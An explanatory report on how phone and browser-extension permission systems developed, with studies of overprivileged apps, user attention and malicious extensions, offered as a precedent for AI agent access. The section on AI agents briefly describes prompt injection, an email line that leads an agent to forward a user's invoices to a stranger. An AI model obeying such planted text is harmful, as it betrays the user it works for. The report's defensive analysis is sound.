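# Smartphone and Browser-Extension Permissions as a Precedent for AI Agent Access

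## What a permission system decides

A permission is a piece of software's right to use a resource or take a kind of action, such as reading the contact list or sending a text message. The operating system or browser enforces it. Since 2008, phone and browser makers have tried many ways of granting permissions. They have asked users, first at installation and later at the moment of use, let app stores refuse permissions on behalf of all users, and revoked permissions from unused apps. Researchers have measured how users, developers and businesses responded.

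That history matters again because of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads a person's email, edits files or places orders for them. An agent needs some access to be useful, but one with access to everything can do a great deal of damage, by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Phone makers faced much the same problem with apps.

### Isolation and its openings

On a traditional desktop computer, a program inherits all the privileges of the person who runs it, as Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) note in *How to Ask For Permission*. A card game can therefore read that person's tax returns. In *The Android Platform Security Model*, Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) illustrate the consequence with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Ransomware that changes only files the user's account may change breaks none of the operating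 system's rules.

Phones take the opposite default and isolate each app, an arrangement engineers call a sandbox. Android, Google's phone operating system, does this with a mechanism that once separated the human users of a shared computer. It gives each app its own user number and process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks an app from files that belong to another number. Google's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission, which fails because the app's user number lacks the privilege. Apple's iOS gives each app its own home directory. An app that needs anything beyond that directory must go through services that the system provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*.

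A fully sealed app could not find the nearest pharmacy or attach a photo to a message, so the sandbox needs openings, and permissions control them. Each Android app's package includes a file in which the developer lists the permissions the app may need. When the app requests the phone's position, the location service checks whether that app's user number holds the location permission, then supplies the position or refuses. Android's developer documentation divides what permissions guard into restricted data, such as contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. Restricted actions are easy to overlook on a phone, but they will matter a good deal for agents.

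### Least privilege

The usual standard for judging permissions is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. An app that holds or requests permissions it does not use is overprivileged, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gets the unused permissions too.

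Other principles on the 1975 list also apply to permissions. A system should deny access unless someone has granted it. It should check every access, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. The protection should also be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. The last two principles conflict on a phone, where being asked at every use would soon become unbearable, so phones remember answers. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, rather than as absolute rules.

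They also saw a limit that still applies to app permissions, which control whether an app can reach data outside its sandbox but not what happens to the data afterward. In 1975, few systems kept any control over information after its release. Today Google and Apple both require developers to declare how they use personal data, but neither company can check what happens on a developer's own servers, as Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. In their experiment, they gave 465 participants an app that uploaded whatever each participant allowed from contacts, calendar, current location and at most ten photos. Language models often drew accurate and intrusive conclusions from this data about the participants and people close to them.

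### Who decides, when, how finely, and what refusal does

Four parties can decide what an app may access. The user can grant or refuse a request, the developer chooses what to request, the store can decline to carry the app, and the maker of the operating system determines what access is available at all. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who work at Google, describe Android as a system of multi-party consent, in which user, developer and platform must all agree. For example, when a user sends a photo from one app to another, the user picks the receiving app, the first app's developer has built a way to share, the second app's developer has built a way to receive, and the operating system passes on only that photo.

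In practice the parties have unequal power. Android allows the installer, which on most phones is the Google Play store, to withhold access to text messages and call logs, and the user cannot overrule it. Apple goes further by requiring every iOS app outside the European Union to come through its App Store, where both software and human reviewers examine it, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

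Timing is the next difference. A decision can fall at installation, at the moment of use, or afterwards, when a user opens the settings and revokes what an app already holds. Felt and colleagues ranked the ways of granting a permission by how much of the user's attention each one takes:

- Automatic grants take none. They suit actions that are merely annoying or easy to undo, such as changing the wallpaper.
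- Screens that the operating system controls and that form part of the task take little. The main example is the picker, on which the user selects one photo or contact and the app receives only that item.
- Runtime prompts interrupt the user with a question when an app first tries to use a resource.
- Install-time warnings come last in the ranking, because they stand between people and the app they want and look much alike from one app to the next.

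The ranking is based on habituation, people's tendency to pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. When Felt and colleagues sorted 83 smartphone permissions by their own criteria, 55% could be automatic, 23% could use a picker or something like it, 16% needed a runtime prompt and 6% needed a warning at installation. They then applied the scheme to the twenty most popular free iPhone apps and counted an average of 0.25 prompts per app. They did not test the scheme on users, so the results support a claim about how many prompts are avoidable but provide little evidence of how well people would answer the rest.

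A platform also decides how finely to divide access. It can divide it by resource (contacts, camera), by item (a single photo), by website, or by time, as when Android lets an app see the phone's location only while the app is in use. Finer division fits least privilege better but means asking the user more questions. Android compromises by enforcing permissions individually but grouping related ones into a single prompt. For a few especially powerful kinds of access, such as reading every notification, an app cannot trigger a prompt, and the user has to find the switch in the settings.

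When a user refuses a permission, the app may not install, may run without one feature, or may crash because its developer didn't plan for refusal. An operating system can also give the app false data so that it keeps running without detecting the refusal. A right to refuse is of little use if refusing breaks the rest of the app, and whether it does depends as much on developers as on the platform.

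### Six phone systems in 2011

*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compares six phone operating systems then in use and shows how much designers disagreed at the start.

| System (maker) | Permissions open to outside apps | When the user decided | What refusal did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android (Google) | 75 | At installation | The app did not install |
| BlackBerry OS (Research in Motion) | 24 | At use, or at any time in settings | The app ran, but some apps malfunctioned |
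| Windows Phone 7 (Microsoft) | 15 | Before installation | The app did not install |
| iOS (Apple) | 1 | At first use of location | The app got no location |
| WebOS (HP) | 1 | At first use of another app's media | The app could not read the media |
| Maemo (Nokia) | 0 | Never | The user had nothing to refuse |

Android had 137 permissions in all, but it reserved some of them for software that came with the phone or was signed by the firmware developer. BlackBerry let users allow an action once, always allow it or always deny it, and Au and colleagues rated its design high for both control and information. They doubted that users gained much from this, because developers generally did not write apps to work with only some of their permissions.

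Maemo and Apple have similar counts in the table, zero and one, but their systems were very different. Maemo left apps unconstrained, while Apple relied on its reviewers to keep bad apps out of the store and asked the user a single question. Researchers also count permissions differently, and a year later Felt and colleagues put the figures at 124 for Android and two for iOS. The counts still show that Apple and Google had opposite ideas of how much to show the user. Their approaches have since become more alike. Apple now has separate permissions for the camera, contacts, microphone, photos, calendars and many other things, and Android long ago stopped asking for everything at installation.

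### Usefulness, and for whom

Companies that oppose a restriction usually say that it will make software worse. There are several ways to test that, none of them complete.

The most direct way to measure the effect of restricting access is to count the tasks that still work. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (2011) did this for AppFence, a modified Android that could give apps fake data in place of private data or stop private data from leaving the phone. The researchers ran 50 apps automatically and recorded screenshots to see where the protections changed what the user got. This kind of test catches broken features but misses apps that developers never build because the access is no longer there.

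Installs and ratings show what people choose, though permissions are only one of many reasons to choose an app. *When Private Information Settles the Bill* (Kummer and Schulte, 2018) used data on 300,000 apps from Google's store in 2012 and 2014 and found lower demand for apps with privacy-sensitive permissions, after accounting for price and functionality. It also found that cheaper apps used more of those permissions; some developers charge less and take data instead. These market-wide patterns do not establish what would happen to a given app if it dropped a permission.

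The remaining measure is the user's time and attention, which go into prompts, settings menus and doing by hand what the software could have done. Felt and colleagues treat attention as a shared resource that apps can exhaust. People who have clicked through one warning too often take less notice of similar ones, so a needless prompt in one app makes the prompts in all the others less effective.

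A single change to a permission can score well on one measure and badly on another because it affects people differently. If someone denies a free weather app their location and types in the name of their town instead, they lose a few seconds. The developer may lose money if advertisers pay more for users they can locate, and the advertiser loses the record of where that person goes. A user who denies a navigation app the same permission loses most of the product. It would be misleading to call both outcomes a loss of usefulness without saying who loses it.

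Developers have reasons to ask for too many permissions. Au and colleagues point out that an extra permission makes an app more likely to work, while developers can't see the benefit of removing one because no one tells them how many people saw the list and chose another app. Companies that sell advertising also have a large financial stake in access to data. Radway and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 report to the US securities regulator, in which the company named reduced access to data signals as a significant risk to its advertising business.

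### AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each action is a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email. In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model calls a weather service, the software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text the model processes next, and the model then makes another call to write the file. A connector gives an agent standing access to the user's account with another service, such as a mailbox or a calendar. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction, such as a line in an incoming email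 that tells it to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The attack can work because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model in one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way. They argue that established operating-system security techniques, including least privilege, would address many of the resulting weaknesses, though some agent capabilities remain insecure by design.

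### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

The dates below mark when each approach arrived. Most of them are still in force, and they overlap.

| Year | Case |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Android launches with install-time permissions, which users accept as a block |
| 2010 | Google opens its Chrome browser to extensions, many of which request access to every website |
| 2015 | Android 6.0 adopts runtime prompts, which iOS already used for location |
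| 2018 | Google Play announces limits on access to text messages and call logs; limits on background location follow in 2020 |
| 2019 | Android 10 introduces scoped storage, which narrows apps' access to shared files |
| 2020 | Android 11 begins to remove permissions from apps that people have stopped using |
| 2020–2021 | iOS and then Android add indicators that light up when an app uses the camera or microphone, and Android adds a privacy dashboard |
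| 2021 | Apple's App Tracking Transparency requires apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites |
| 2025 | Coding agents spread, with approval prompts that ask the user to allow or deny an action before it runs |
| 2025–2026 | Consumer assistants gain connectors to mail, calendars and other accounts, along with rules that users set in advance |

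## Android's install-time permissions, 2008 to 2015

From its launch in 2008 until 2015, Android had users decide on an app's permissions when they installed it. The phone showed the permissions the developer had requested, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. A user could not, for example, allow access to the camera but refuse access to contacts. The app kept these permissions until the user uninstalled it.

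Google had Android ask for permissions only once, at installation, to keep users' attention. According to Android's security documentation, cited by Felt, Ha and colleagues in *Android Permissions* (2012), people who see too many prompts start saying OK to all of them. The design also depended on developers asking only for the permissions their apps needed. By 2012 researchers had tested both assumptions.

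### The list and the screen

Android 2.2, released in 2010, defined 134 permissions in three tiers, according to *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011). Normal permissions covered minor actions such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions covered actions such as sending text messages, which can cost money, and reading the contact list. The third tier, which included permission to delete other apps, was in practice reserved for software that came with the phone.

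On the installation screen, each permission appeared in small type under a large category heading such as "Phone calls". Users had to tap a permission to read an explanation. Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues reported in *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012) that the screen had no cancel button, so users who disliked the list had to leave with the phone's back or home button. Users who double-tapped on the previous screen skipped the list and accepted everything on it.

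Google removed apps that people reported as malicious, but at the time it did not review apps before they entered its store, so the user was the only check on an app before installation.

### Finding permissions an app does not use

Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to learn whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. It compares the permissions an app declares with those its code could use.

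The researchers first had to find out which permission each Android function requires. Android's checks were scattered through the system's code, with no central policy, and the official documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so they worked out the rules by experiment. They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called as many functions as they could. An automatic test generator, which used the results of some calls as inputs to others, reached 60% of the functions. A second generator, whose tests a person could edit, raised coverage to 85%. The team then ran tests with and without each permission to confirm the results. The final map listed 1,259 functions that check permissions, about sixteen times as many as the documentation. Six of the 78 documented entries did not match what the phone did.

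In the second step, Stowaway takes a compiled app apart and extracts the Android functions it calls, the system databases it addresses and the messages it exchanges with other apps. It looks each of these up in the map to find the largest set of permissions the app could need.

The last step is to subtract the permissions the code could need from those the developer declared. Any that remain are unnecessary, and an app that has any is overprivileged.

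A hypothetical app identifies plants. The user photographs a leaf, the app sends the picture to the developer's server, and the server returns the plant's name. The developer has declared four permissions.

| Declared permission | What the code does | In N? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Connects to the developer's server | Yes |
| View network state | Checks for a connection before sending | Yes |
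| View Wi-Fi state | Makes no call that requires it | No |
| Camera | Asks the phone's own camera app to take the picture | No |

The plant app requests four permissions but needs only two. Surprisingly, it doesn't need the camera permission, even though it is useless without photographs. The phone's camera app takes the picture and needs the permission, while the plant app only receives the result. A user who read the permission list carefully would have found nothing odd.

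Stowaway can underestimate or overestimate overprivilege. It counts code that never runs, so it misses some overprivilege. It can also miss calls made through reflection, where the app works out a function's name only while running, and then wrongly report a permission as unnecessary.

### A third of apps, and why

In October 2010 the team downloaded 964 apps, most of them among the store's most popular, and kept 940 after setting some aside to train the tool. They checked 40 by hand and confirmed 17 of the 18 that Stowaway had flagged for requesting unnecessary permissions. Of the other 900, Stowaway flagged 323, or 35.8%. It could not handle reflection in 105 of the 900. Among the remaining 795, it flagged 32.7%, which falls to about 30% after allowing for false alarms. The usual summary, that a third of apps asked for too much, is fair.

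Most of them did not ask for much too much. Among the overprivileged apps in the group of 795, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took this as evidence that developers were trying to follow least privilege and getting it wrong, and the errors they traced support that reading:

- Some developers asked for a permission that another app needed in order to do the work. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, like the plant app above.
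- Permissions with similar names caused confusion. Of the apps that did not need the Wi-Fi permission, 71% had a real need for the network one.
- Bad advice spread by copying. In May 2011, the third-highest Google result for one Wi-Fi notification wrongly claimed that it required a permission.
- Old and temporary requests stayed in. Among overprivileged apps, 8% asked for location permissions that Google had retired in 2008, and some released apps still had a permission meant for testing with fake locations.

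The documentation even named one permission that did not exist, and five of the 900 apps requested it.

Developers also had reasons other than confusion to request more permissions than they needed. Stevens, Ganz and colleagues suggest in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps* (2013) that developers over-request to spare users the crashes that a missing permission causes. Android also would not update an app automatically if the new version asked for more permissions, which gave developers a reason to request at the start any permission they expected to need later. Au and colleagues saw a risk that a long list of permissions would put users off, but the size of that risk would depend on how many users read the list.

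### Did it get worse?

Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years (*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, 2012). Apps added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times. Fewer than 2% of these changes were due to changes in Android itself, so developers were mostly asking for access that had been available all along. Two-thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission.

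The researchers also ran Stowaway on every version. A quarter of the apps were overprivileged throughout, 19.6% became overprivileged, and 11.6% stopped being so. The overprivileged share therefore rose from about 37% to about 45%.

That increase is less certain than it looks, because Stowaway's map describes Android 2.2 and, as Stevens and colleagues warn, the tool treats any permission missing from the map as unnecessary. In their own sample of 10,300 free apps, the overprivileged share fell from 44% to 39% once they ignored such permissions. Among the five permissions that Wei and colleagues found newly overprivileged apps added most often, one covers near-field communication, the short-range radio behind contactless payment. Android gained that permission only in version 2.3. The map probably had no entry for it, in which case apps that used it properly would have counted as overprivileged.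 The growth in requests is much better established because it doesn't depend on the map.

Wei and colleagues also examined 346 apps that manufacturers had preinstalled on phones, and found 66% of them overprivileged. Users never saw an installation screen for these apps, and most users could not remove them.

### Who read the list

In the autumn of 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues ran a survey and a laboratory study so that they could check the results of each against the other. They recruited survey respondents through advertisements inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offered a free song as payment, and kept 308 valid responses. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% of respondents included permissions. This figure is self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate how careful they are.

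For the laboratory study, the researchers met 25 Android users from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop and said nothing about security. Participants used their own phones to find and install a shopping coupon app, talking through what they were doing. After participants passed the permissions screen, the researchers asked them what had been on it. Of the 24 whose answers counted, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten (42%) had not looked but knew that such a list existed, and the other ten did not know. With so few people, the true share who looked could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the two methods gave nearly the same figure.

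Three of the ten who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. Roughly 90% of apps displayed at least one permission warning, so users had become habituated to the warnings even though Android showed them only once per app.

Users also understood permissions poorly. Only eight of 302 survey respondents, about 3%, correctly answered all three of their multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. This figure understates what users knew, because an answer counted only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong one. About half of all answers contained at least one correct choice. For the camera permission, the correct answer was all four options, including viewing and deleting other apps' pictures. The researchers learned only later that any app could do those two things without permission.

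In the laboratory study, participants looked at the permissions of an app they had recently used and described each one in their own words. On average, they got 39% right. The researchers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To know that an app cannot send messages, a user has to know that there is a separate permission for sending them and notice that it is missing from the list. One participant with some Android programming experience also got this wrong.

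The category headings added to the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of the people who answered a question about it thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle in the summer of 2011 and asked them to explain ten permissions. None understood all ten, and most just repeated the words on the screen. Many said they read or skimmed the lists, but they relied far more on ratings, reviews and word of mouth. Observation is better evidence than interviews of whether people read the lists, so the coffee-shop figure deserves more weight.

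Google left users to decide whether to trust an app, but all 20 people interviewed believed, or at least hoped, that someone screened apps before they went on sale. Some described elaborate checks for viruses, copyright violations and ease of use.

Part of the trouble was that the list appeared after people had already picked an app. Kelley later helped design a short "Privacy Facts" display that appeared while they were still choosing. In tests with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online, it helped users choose apps that requested fewer permissions, according to a research summary from IGERT, a US graduate training programme. Some of the inattention was therefore due to how permissions were presented, not to indifference to privacy.

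### What the extra access bought

The permissions that Stowaway flagged did not benefit users, except where the flag was a false alarm. The developer of the plant app could delete the camera permission and nobody would notice. Developers benefited because the extra permissions protected them against crashes and interrupted updates.

Permissions that an app uses but similar apps do without are harder to judge. In *There are Many Apps for That*, Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017) compared apps that do much the same job, such as flashlights or alarm clocks. They assembled 2,500 groups of apps from Google's store by searching for common terms and measuring how similar the apps' descriptions were. They counted a permission as extraneous if no more than 10% of the apps in a group used it, as with a flashlight that reads contacts. The team then took lists of installed apps from 28,476 phones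 whose owners had volunteered data for research, and kept only the apps those people still used.

On average, 43.5% of the apps on a phone had a substitute that did a similar job with less unusual access. About four in five substitutes were rated within half a star of the original, which suggests that people liked them about as well.

Matching descriptions do not prove that two apps are equally useful. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual permission may support an attractive extra feature, and someone may have chosen the app for that feature. A rating margin of half a star either way is also generous on a five-star scale. Although the paper describes the substitutes as needing fewer permissions, its ranking penalises an app more for requesting rare permissions than for requesting many, so a phone book that reads and writes contacts can rank above one that uses only the camera.

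Users could therefore probably have had the same basic function with less access for a large minority of apps, though it is unknown whether they would have missed anything else. The gain for a whole phone would have been smaller than the 43.5% figure suggests, because a permission stays in use until every app that holds it is removed. If owners had made every recommended swap, about 37% of phones would have ended with the same number of permissions in use, 31% with one fewer and 13% with two fewer.

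Apps often include libraries, packages of ready-made code from other companies, which run with all the app's permissions. Taylor and colleagues also found that in a sample of 1,400 apps with extraneous permissions, 25.6% contained library code that could use them, most often to obtain the phone's location. The analysis doesn't show how often the libraries did so, but it does mean that in some apps the extra access was worth more to another company than to the user.

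### Harm, and the attentive minority

An unused permission does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous if an attacker takes over the app, or if a later version starts to use the permission, which it can do without asking the user again. Stowaway's result therefore measures avoidable risk and does not show that a third of apps abused their users.

Felt, Ha and colleagues suggested that low attention might not matter much if a few careful users protected everyone else. Five of their 25 laboratory participants knew about permissions and correctly described at least 70% of the ones they saw. If such users wrote bad reviews of intrusive apps, others would benefit without reading the permissions themselves. These reviews could have reached many users, since 71% of survey respondents had read some kind of review before their last download, and six laboratory participants had learned about permissions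 from reviews or news articles.

The five users were poorly placed to warn others about apps. Only two had ever cancelled an installation because of permissions. None had formal technical training, and Android didn't let them see what an app did with its access, so they could warn others about the permissions it requested but not about how it behaved.

Later evidence gives the idea limited support. Wei and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Chia and others, which covered Facebook and Chrome as well as Android and found that app ratings were not a reliable sign of privacy risk. Ratings should have been more informative if careful reviewers had been marking intrusive apps down. Taylor and colleagues found similar ratings for apps and their less intrusive substitutes, which also suggests that reviewers weren't doing this, although people rate apps for many reasons besides permissions. Kummer and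 Schulte found lower demand for apps with privacy-sensitive permissions, as one would expect if some users did pay attention, but this doesn't show that those users protected anyone else.

In 2012, Felt and colleagues advised against letting users refuse individual permissions until people understood permissions better, because more choices would complicate the screen without giving users more control. Google introduced individual refusal anyway in 2015 with Android 6.0, which asked for permissions when an app needed them instead of at installation.

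## Browser extensions and access to every website

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking, translation or grammar checking. Google gave extensions for its Chrome browser the same kind of install-time permissions as early Android apps. But a single extension permission can cover every website the user visits, including their bank, email and patient portal, whereas an Android permission covers one kind of data, such as contacts.

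Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one site from reading another site's data unless both sites have arranged for it. Extensions are exempt from this rule, as Somé explains in *EmPoWeb* (2019). If a user is logged in to a bank, an extension with access to the bank's site can read the account pages.

### The manifest

Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. Some permissions cover a browser function, such as bookmarks, downloads or browsing history. Host permissions let the extension read and change the pages of particular websites. A host permission can cover a single site or, with the entry all_urls, every site. Somé prints a sample manifest in which seven short entries give an extension access to every website, to the user's cookies, history and bookmarks, and to a list of the other installed extensions.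 The same entries let it store its own data and save files to the computer.

Extensions do much of their work through content scripts, code that runs inside a web page and can read its text, fill in its forms or change how it looks. Content scripts can pass what they find to the extension's background code, which can send it to the developer's server.

Google also offers developers a much narrower permission called activeTab. An extension that relies on it cannot read a page until the user invokes the extension, usually by clicking its icon. According to Google, the extension can then access that tab until the user closes it or moves to a different site. Chrome shows no warning about activeTab at installation. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* points out that the permission also limits the damage if someone takes over the extension, because the attacker has to wait for the user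 to invoke it.

A tool that saves recipes or counts words loses nothing by working this way, since the user has to click it anyway. An ad blocker can't work this way because it has to act before the page loads.

### Controls after installation

Users can narrow an extension's access after they have installed it. Since version 70, Chrome has had three settings for each extension, which Google's *User controls for host permissions* describes:

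- "On all sites" lets the extension run automatically on every site its manifest requests.
- "On specific sites" lets it run automatically on sites the user has chosen. Elsewhere it waits for a click.
- "On click" makes it wait for a click everywhere, much as if the developer had used activeTab.

When an extension tries to access a page that the user has withheld, Chrome marks the extension's icon. If the user allows access, the extension may start at once, or Chrome may ask the user to reload the page. Refusal works less smoothly for background actions. For example, if the extension tries to read a cookie from a withheld site, the attempt fails with an error and Chrome shows the user nothing. Unless the developer has planned for this, the user may see only that a feature has stopped working.

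The settings are not easy to find. As of July 2026, a user had to right-click the extension's icon and open a submenu, according to Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026), which recommends "On click" as the safest choice. ITPro's *Google sets a date for Chrome extension privacy revamp* had presented per-site choice as the replacement for an all-or-nothing system, but all-or-nothing access remained the default. In *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024), Google announced a menu that would make the settings easier to find and assured developers that extensions would still get access at installation to every site they requested. Developers had often raised concerns about changing this default.

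Some developers also advise users to leave access broad. Jungle Scout's *Extension Permissions*, a help page for a tool that collects data from Amazon, recommends "On all sites" but says the choice is the customer's. Customers who prefer the narrower setting have to add each Amazon site by hand. Few Android users looked at a permission list that was shown to them, so it seems unlikely that many Chrome users look for a submenu.

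### Why harmless extensions ask for every site

An extension that requests access to every site triggers a warning that it can read and change all the user's data on all websites. Many ordinary extensions need this access, even though the warning sounds like a description of spyware. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) lists the ten extensions with the most users in July 2023. Five were content blockers, and the others included a grammar checker, a translator and a coupon finder. People expect these tools to work on every site they visit, and the developer cannot list all those sites beforehand.

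Level Access, which makes tools for testing whether websites work for disabled people, says its extensions use all_urls because a customer may want to test any site. The company also says that test data goes to its servers only when the user takes an action, and that Google's reviewers examined the extensions by hand and approved them.

The warning tells users what an extension could do, so it is the same for a grammar checker and a spying tool. Google requires developers to write a reason for each permission they request. These reasons would help to tell the two apart, but users don't see them. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, the developer Samuel Maddock suggested showing users the reasons, though he conceded that developers could write misleading ones.

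Refusing every extension that requests access to all sites would be a poor way to avoid malware. Hsu and colleagues compared 226,762 extensions with no known problems to 10,426 that Google had removed for containing malware. The all_urls entry was the most common host permission in the first group, but no blanket entry was among the ten most common in the malware group. Malicious extensions tended to list individual addresses instead, many of them Google's own, and a quarter of these extensions listed 198 or more addresses. The researchers suggest that malicious developers avoid blanket requests because Google reviews those more closely. The rankings are also affected by large families of near-identical extensions, such as one family of 1,130 removed extensions that all listed Google addresses.

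The number of other permissions separates the groups a little better. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, compared with one for harmless extensions. However, the median was also four for extensions that had security flaws but came from well-meaning developers.

Withholding a permission can still stop an attack. In one group of nine extensions with identical code, Hsu and colleagues found two malicious extensions and seven harmless ones. One of the harmless extensions lacked two permissions that the malicious part of the code needed, so that part could not run.

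### How many ask for more than they use

Firefox once had no permission system for extensions. Every extension could read and write files in the user's home directory, according to *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions* (Rana and Nagda, 2014). Chrome's manifest was a clear improvement because it limited what an extension could access. Rana and Nagda tested how closely the permissions developers requested matched what their extensions needed.

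Rana and Nagda downloaded the 10,047 most popular Chrome extensions and were able to scan 9,558, using the same principle as Stowaway. Almost half of the extensions asked for more permissions than they used. Of these, about 70% had one unnecessary permission and 90% had one or two, which Rana and Nagda attributed to carelessness. Another 192 extensions, 2% of those scanned, had four or more.

The scan probably overstates the problem in one way, because it checked for permission use only in an extension's background scripts. Somé notes that an extension's own windows and settings pages can also use all of its permissions, so an extension that used a permission only there would have counted as overprivileged. More importantly, the scan cannot show whether an extension that reads pages on every site needed access to more than three sites.

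A more recent estimate is close to the old one. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) cites an analysis of over 300,000 extensions, reported by the news site Dark Reading in 2025, in which 51% requested overly permissive access. "Overly permissive" may not mean the same thing as "unused", so the two figures do not show that the situation stayed the same over the decade.

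Google's store rules now require developers to request only the permissions they need. For *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador followed the store for four years to see how well Google enforces its rules in general. Of the 366,617 extensions they collected, 52% were gone by March 2024, and Google had removed 79% of those for breaking a rule. Google was often slow to remove extensions. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious ones stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update.

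In the meantime, users had little to warn them. Among rated extensions, the median rating was 5 out of 5 for harmless ones and 4.997 for malicious ones. This is further evidence that a few careful users will not protect everyone else through reviews.

Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’* reported that Google responded to the study by saying that less than 1% of extensions contained malware. Both sides could be right, because Google was describing the store at one moment, while Hsu and colleagues counted removals over almost three years. They found that malicious extensions had been installed about 280 million times, a total that counts some people more than once. Malicious extensions also had more users on average than harmless ones, 27,000 against 11,000, so their share of the store understates their reach.

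### AI assistants as extensions

AI features have become common in extensions. Of those created for Google's store in the past year, 17% use AI, according to Mihajlija (2026), in *What's new in web extensions*. Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, examined the permissions of 238 AI-powered extensions with more than 1,000 users each, as BetaNews reported in *AI-powered Chrome extensions are watching you…* (2025). Incogni's own account, *Ranking AI-Powered Chrome Extensions by Privacy Risk in 2025*, gives the counts:

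| Permission | Extensions | Share of the 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Current tab after a click (activeTab) | 93 | 39% |
| Inserting code into pages (scripting) | 88 | 37% |
| Every website (all_urls) | 67 | 28% |

The shares can't be added together because an extension can hold more than one of these permissions. Incogni has a commercial interest in people worrying about privacy, but anyone can check counts like these against the manifests. The all_urls figure may understate how many extensions can reach every site, because developers can write the same request in other ways. When Incogni repeated the exercise for 2026 with 442 AI-powered extensions, all of them required at least one permission, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*.

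While these counts cover what assistants are permitted to read, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examines what they actually send. The researchers recorded the network traffic of the ten most popular AI assistant extensions while using them to search, browse and summarise pages. Nine of the ten generated their answers on a server, so page content had to leave the computer, and several sent the entire page. One, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms. In the tests, this included medical records from a university health portal and a social security number entered on the US tax authority's site.

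Many of these tasks require far less access. When a person clicks a button to summarize the article they are reading, activeTab is enough. Some of the assistants also answered search queries automatically, which requires standing access to the search engine but not to sites such as health portals. Assistants that fill in forms across many sites need broader access, and so do agents that act in a browser on the user's behalf.

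### The price of asking later

When an extension updates itself to a version with a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. This prevents a developer from starting with a modest request and expanding it without the user's knowledge. However, a developer who legitimately needs more access later may lose users who were happy with the extension.

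Maddock was one such developer. His extension lets people watch videos together, and he added a permission to get around Chrome's pop-up blocker. Chrome had no permission for pop-ups alone, so he had to request control over a group of website settings, including access to the camera, microphone and location. The extension normally lost about 700 users a day, but after the change it lost 50,000 in a few days. He withdrew the change, but users kept leaving during the 12 hours Google took to approve the new version.

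An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a developer's first request. A grammar checker works on one email site, and its developer may later want it to work everywhere. Of the 100,000 people who reach the installation screen, a request for access to one site puts off 2%, while a request for every site puts off 5%. If the developer starts with one site and asks for every site a year later, a fifth of users don't accept.

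| | Every site from the start | One site first, every site later |
|---|---|---|
| People who decline to install | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| People who install | 95,000 | 98,000 |
| Users lost at the later request | 0 | 19,600 |
| Users left | 95,000 | 78,400 |

A developer who asks for broad access at the start ends up with 16,600 more users than one who asks in two steps. Asking in two steps would keep more users only if fewer than about 3% failed to accept the second request. The developer may never need the broader access, but on these numbers even a 16% chance of needing it makes asking at the start the better choice.

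The real loss may be smaller. Maddock thought most of the users he lost had stopped using his extension some time before but had never removed it. If 10% of the grammar checker's users are like this in both cases, and none of them accept the later request, the gap in active users is 7,100 instead of 16,600. The developer may still care about the inactive users, because the store's user count includes every active copy of Chrome that has the extension installed, even if nobody uses the extension.

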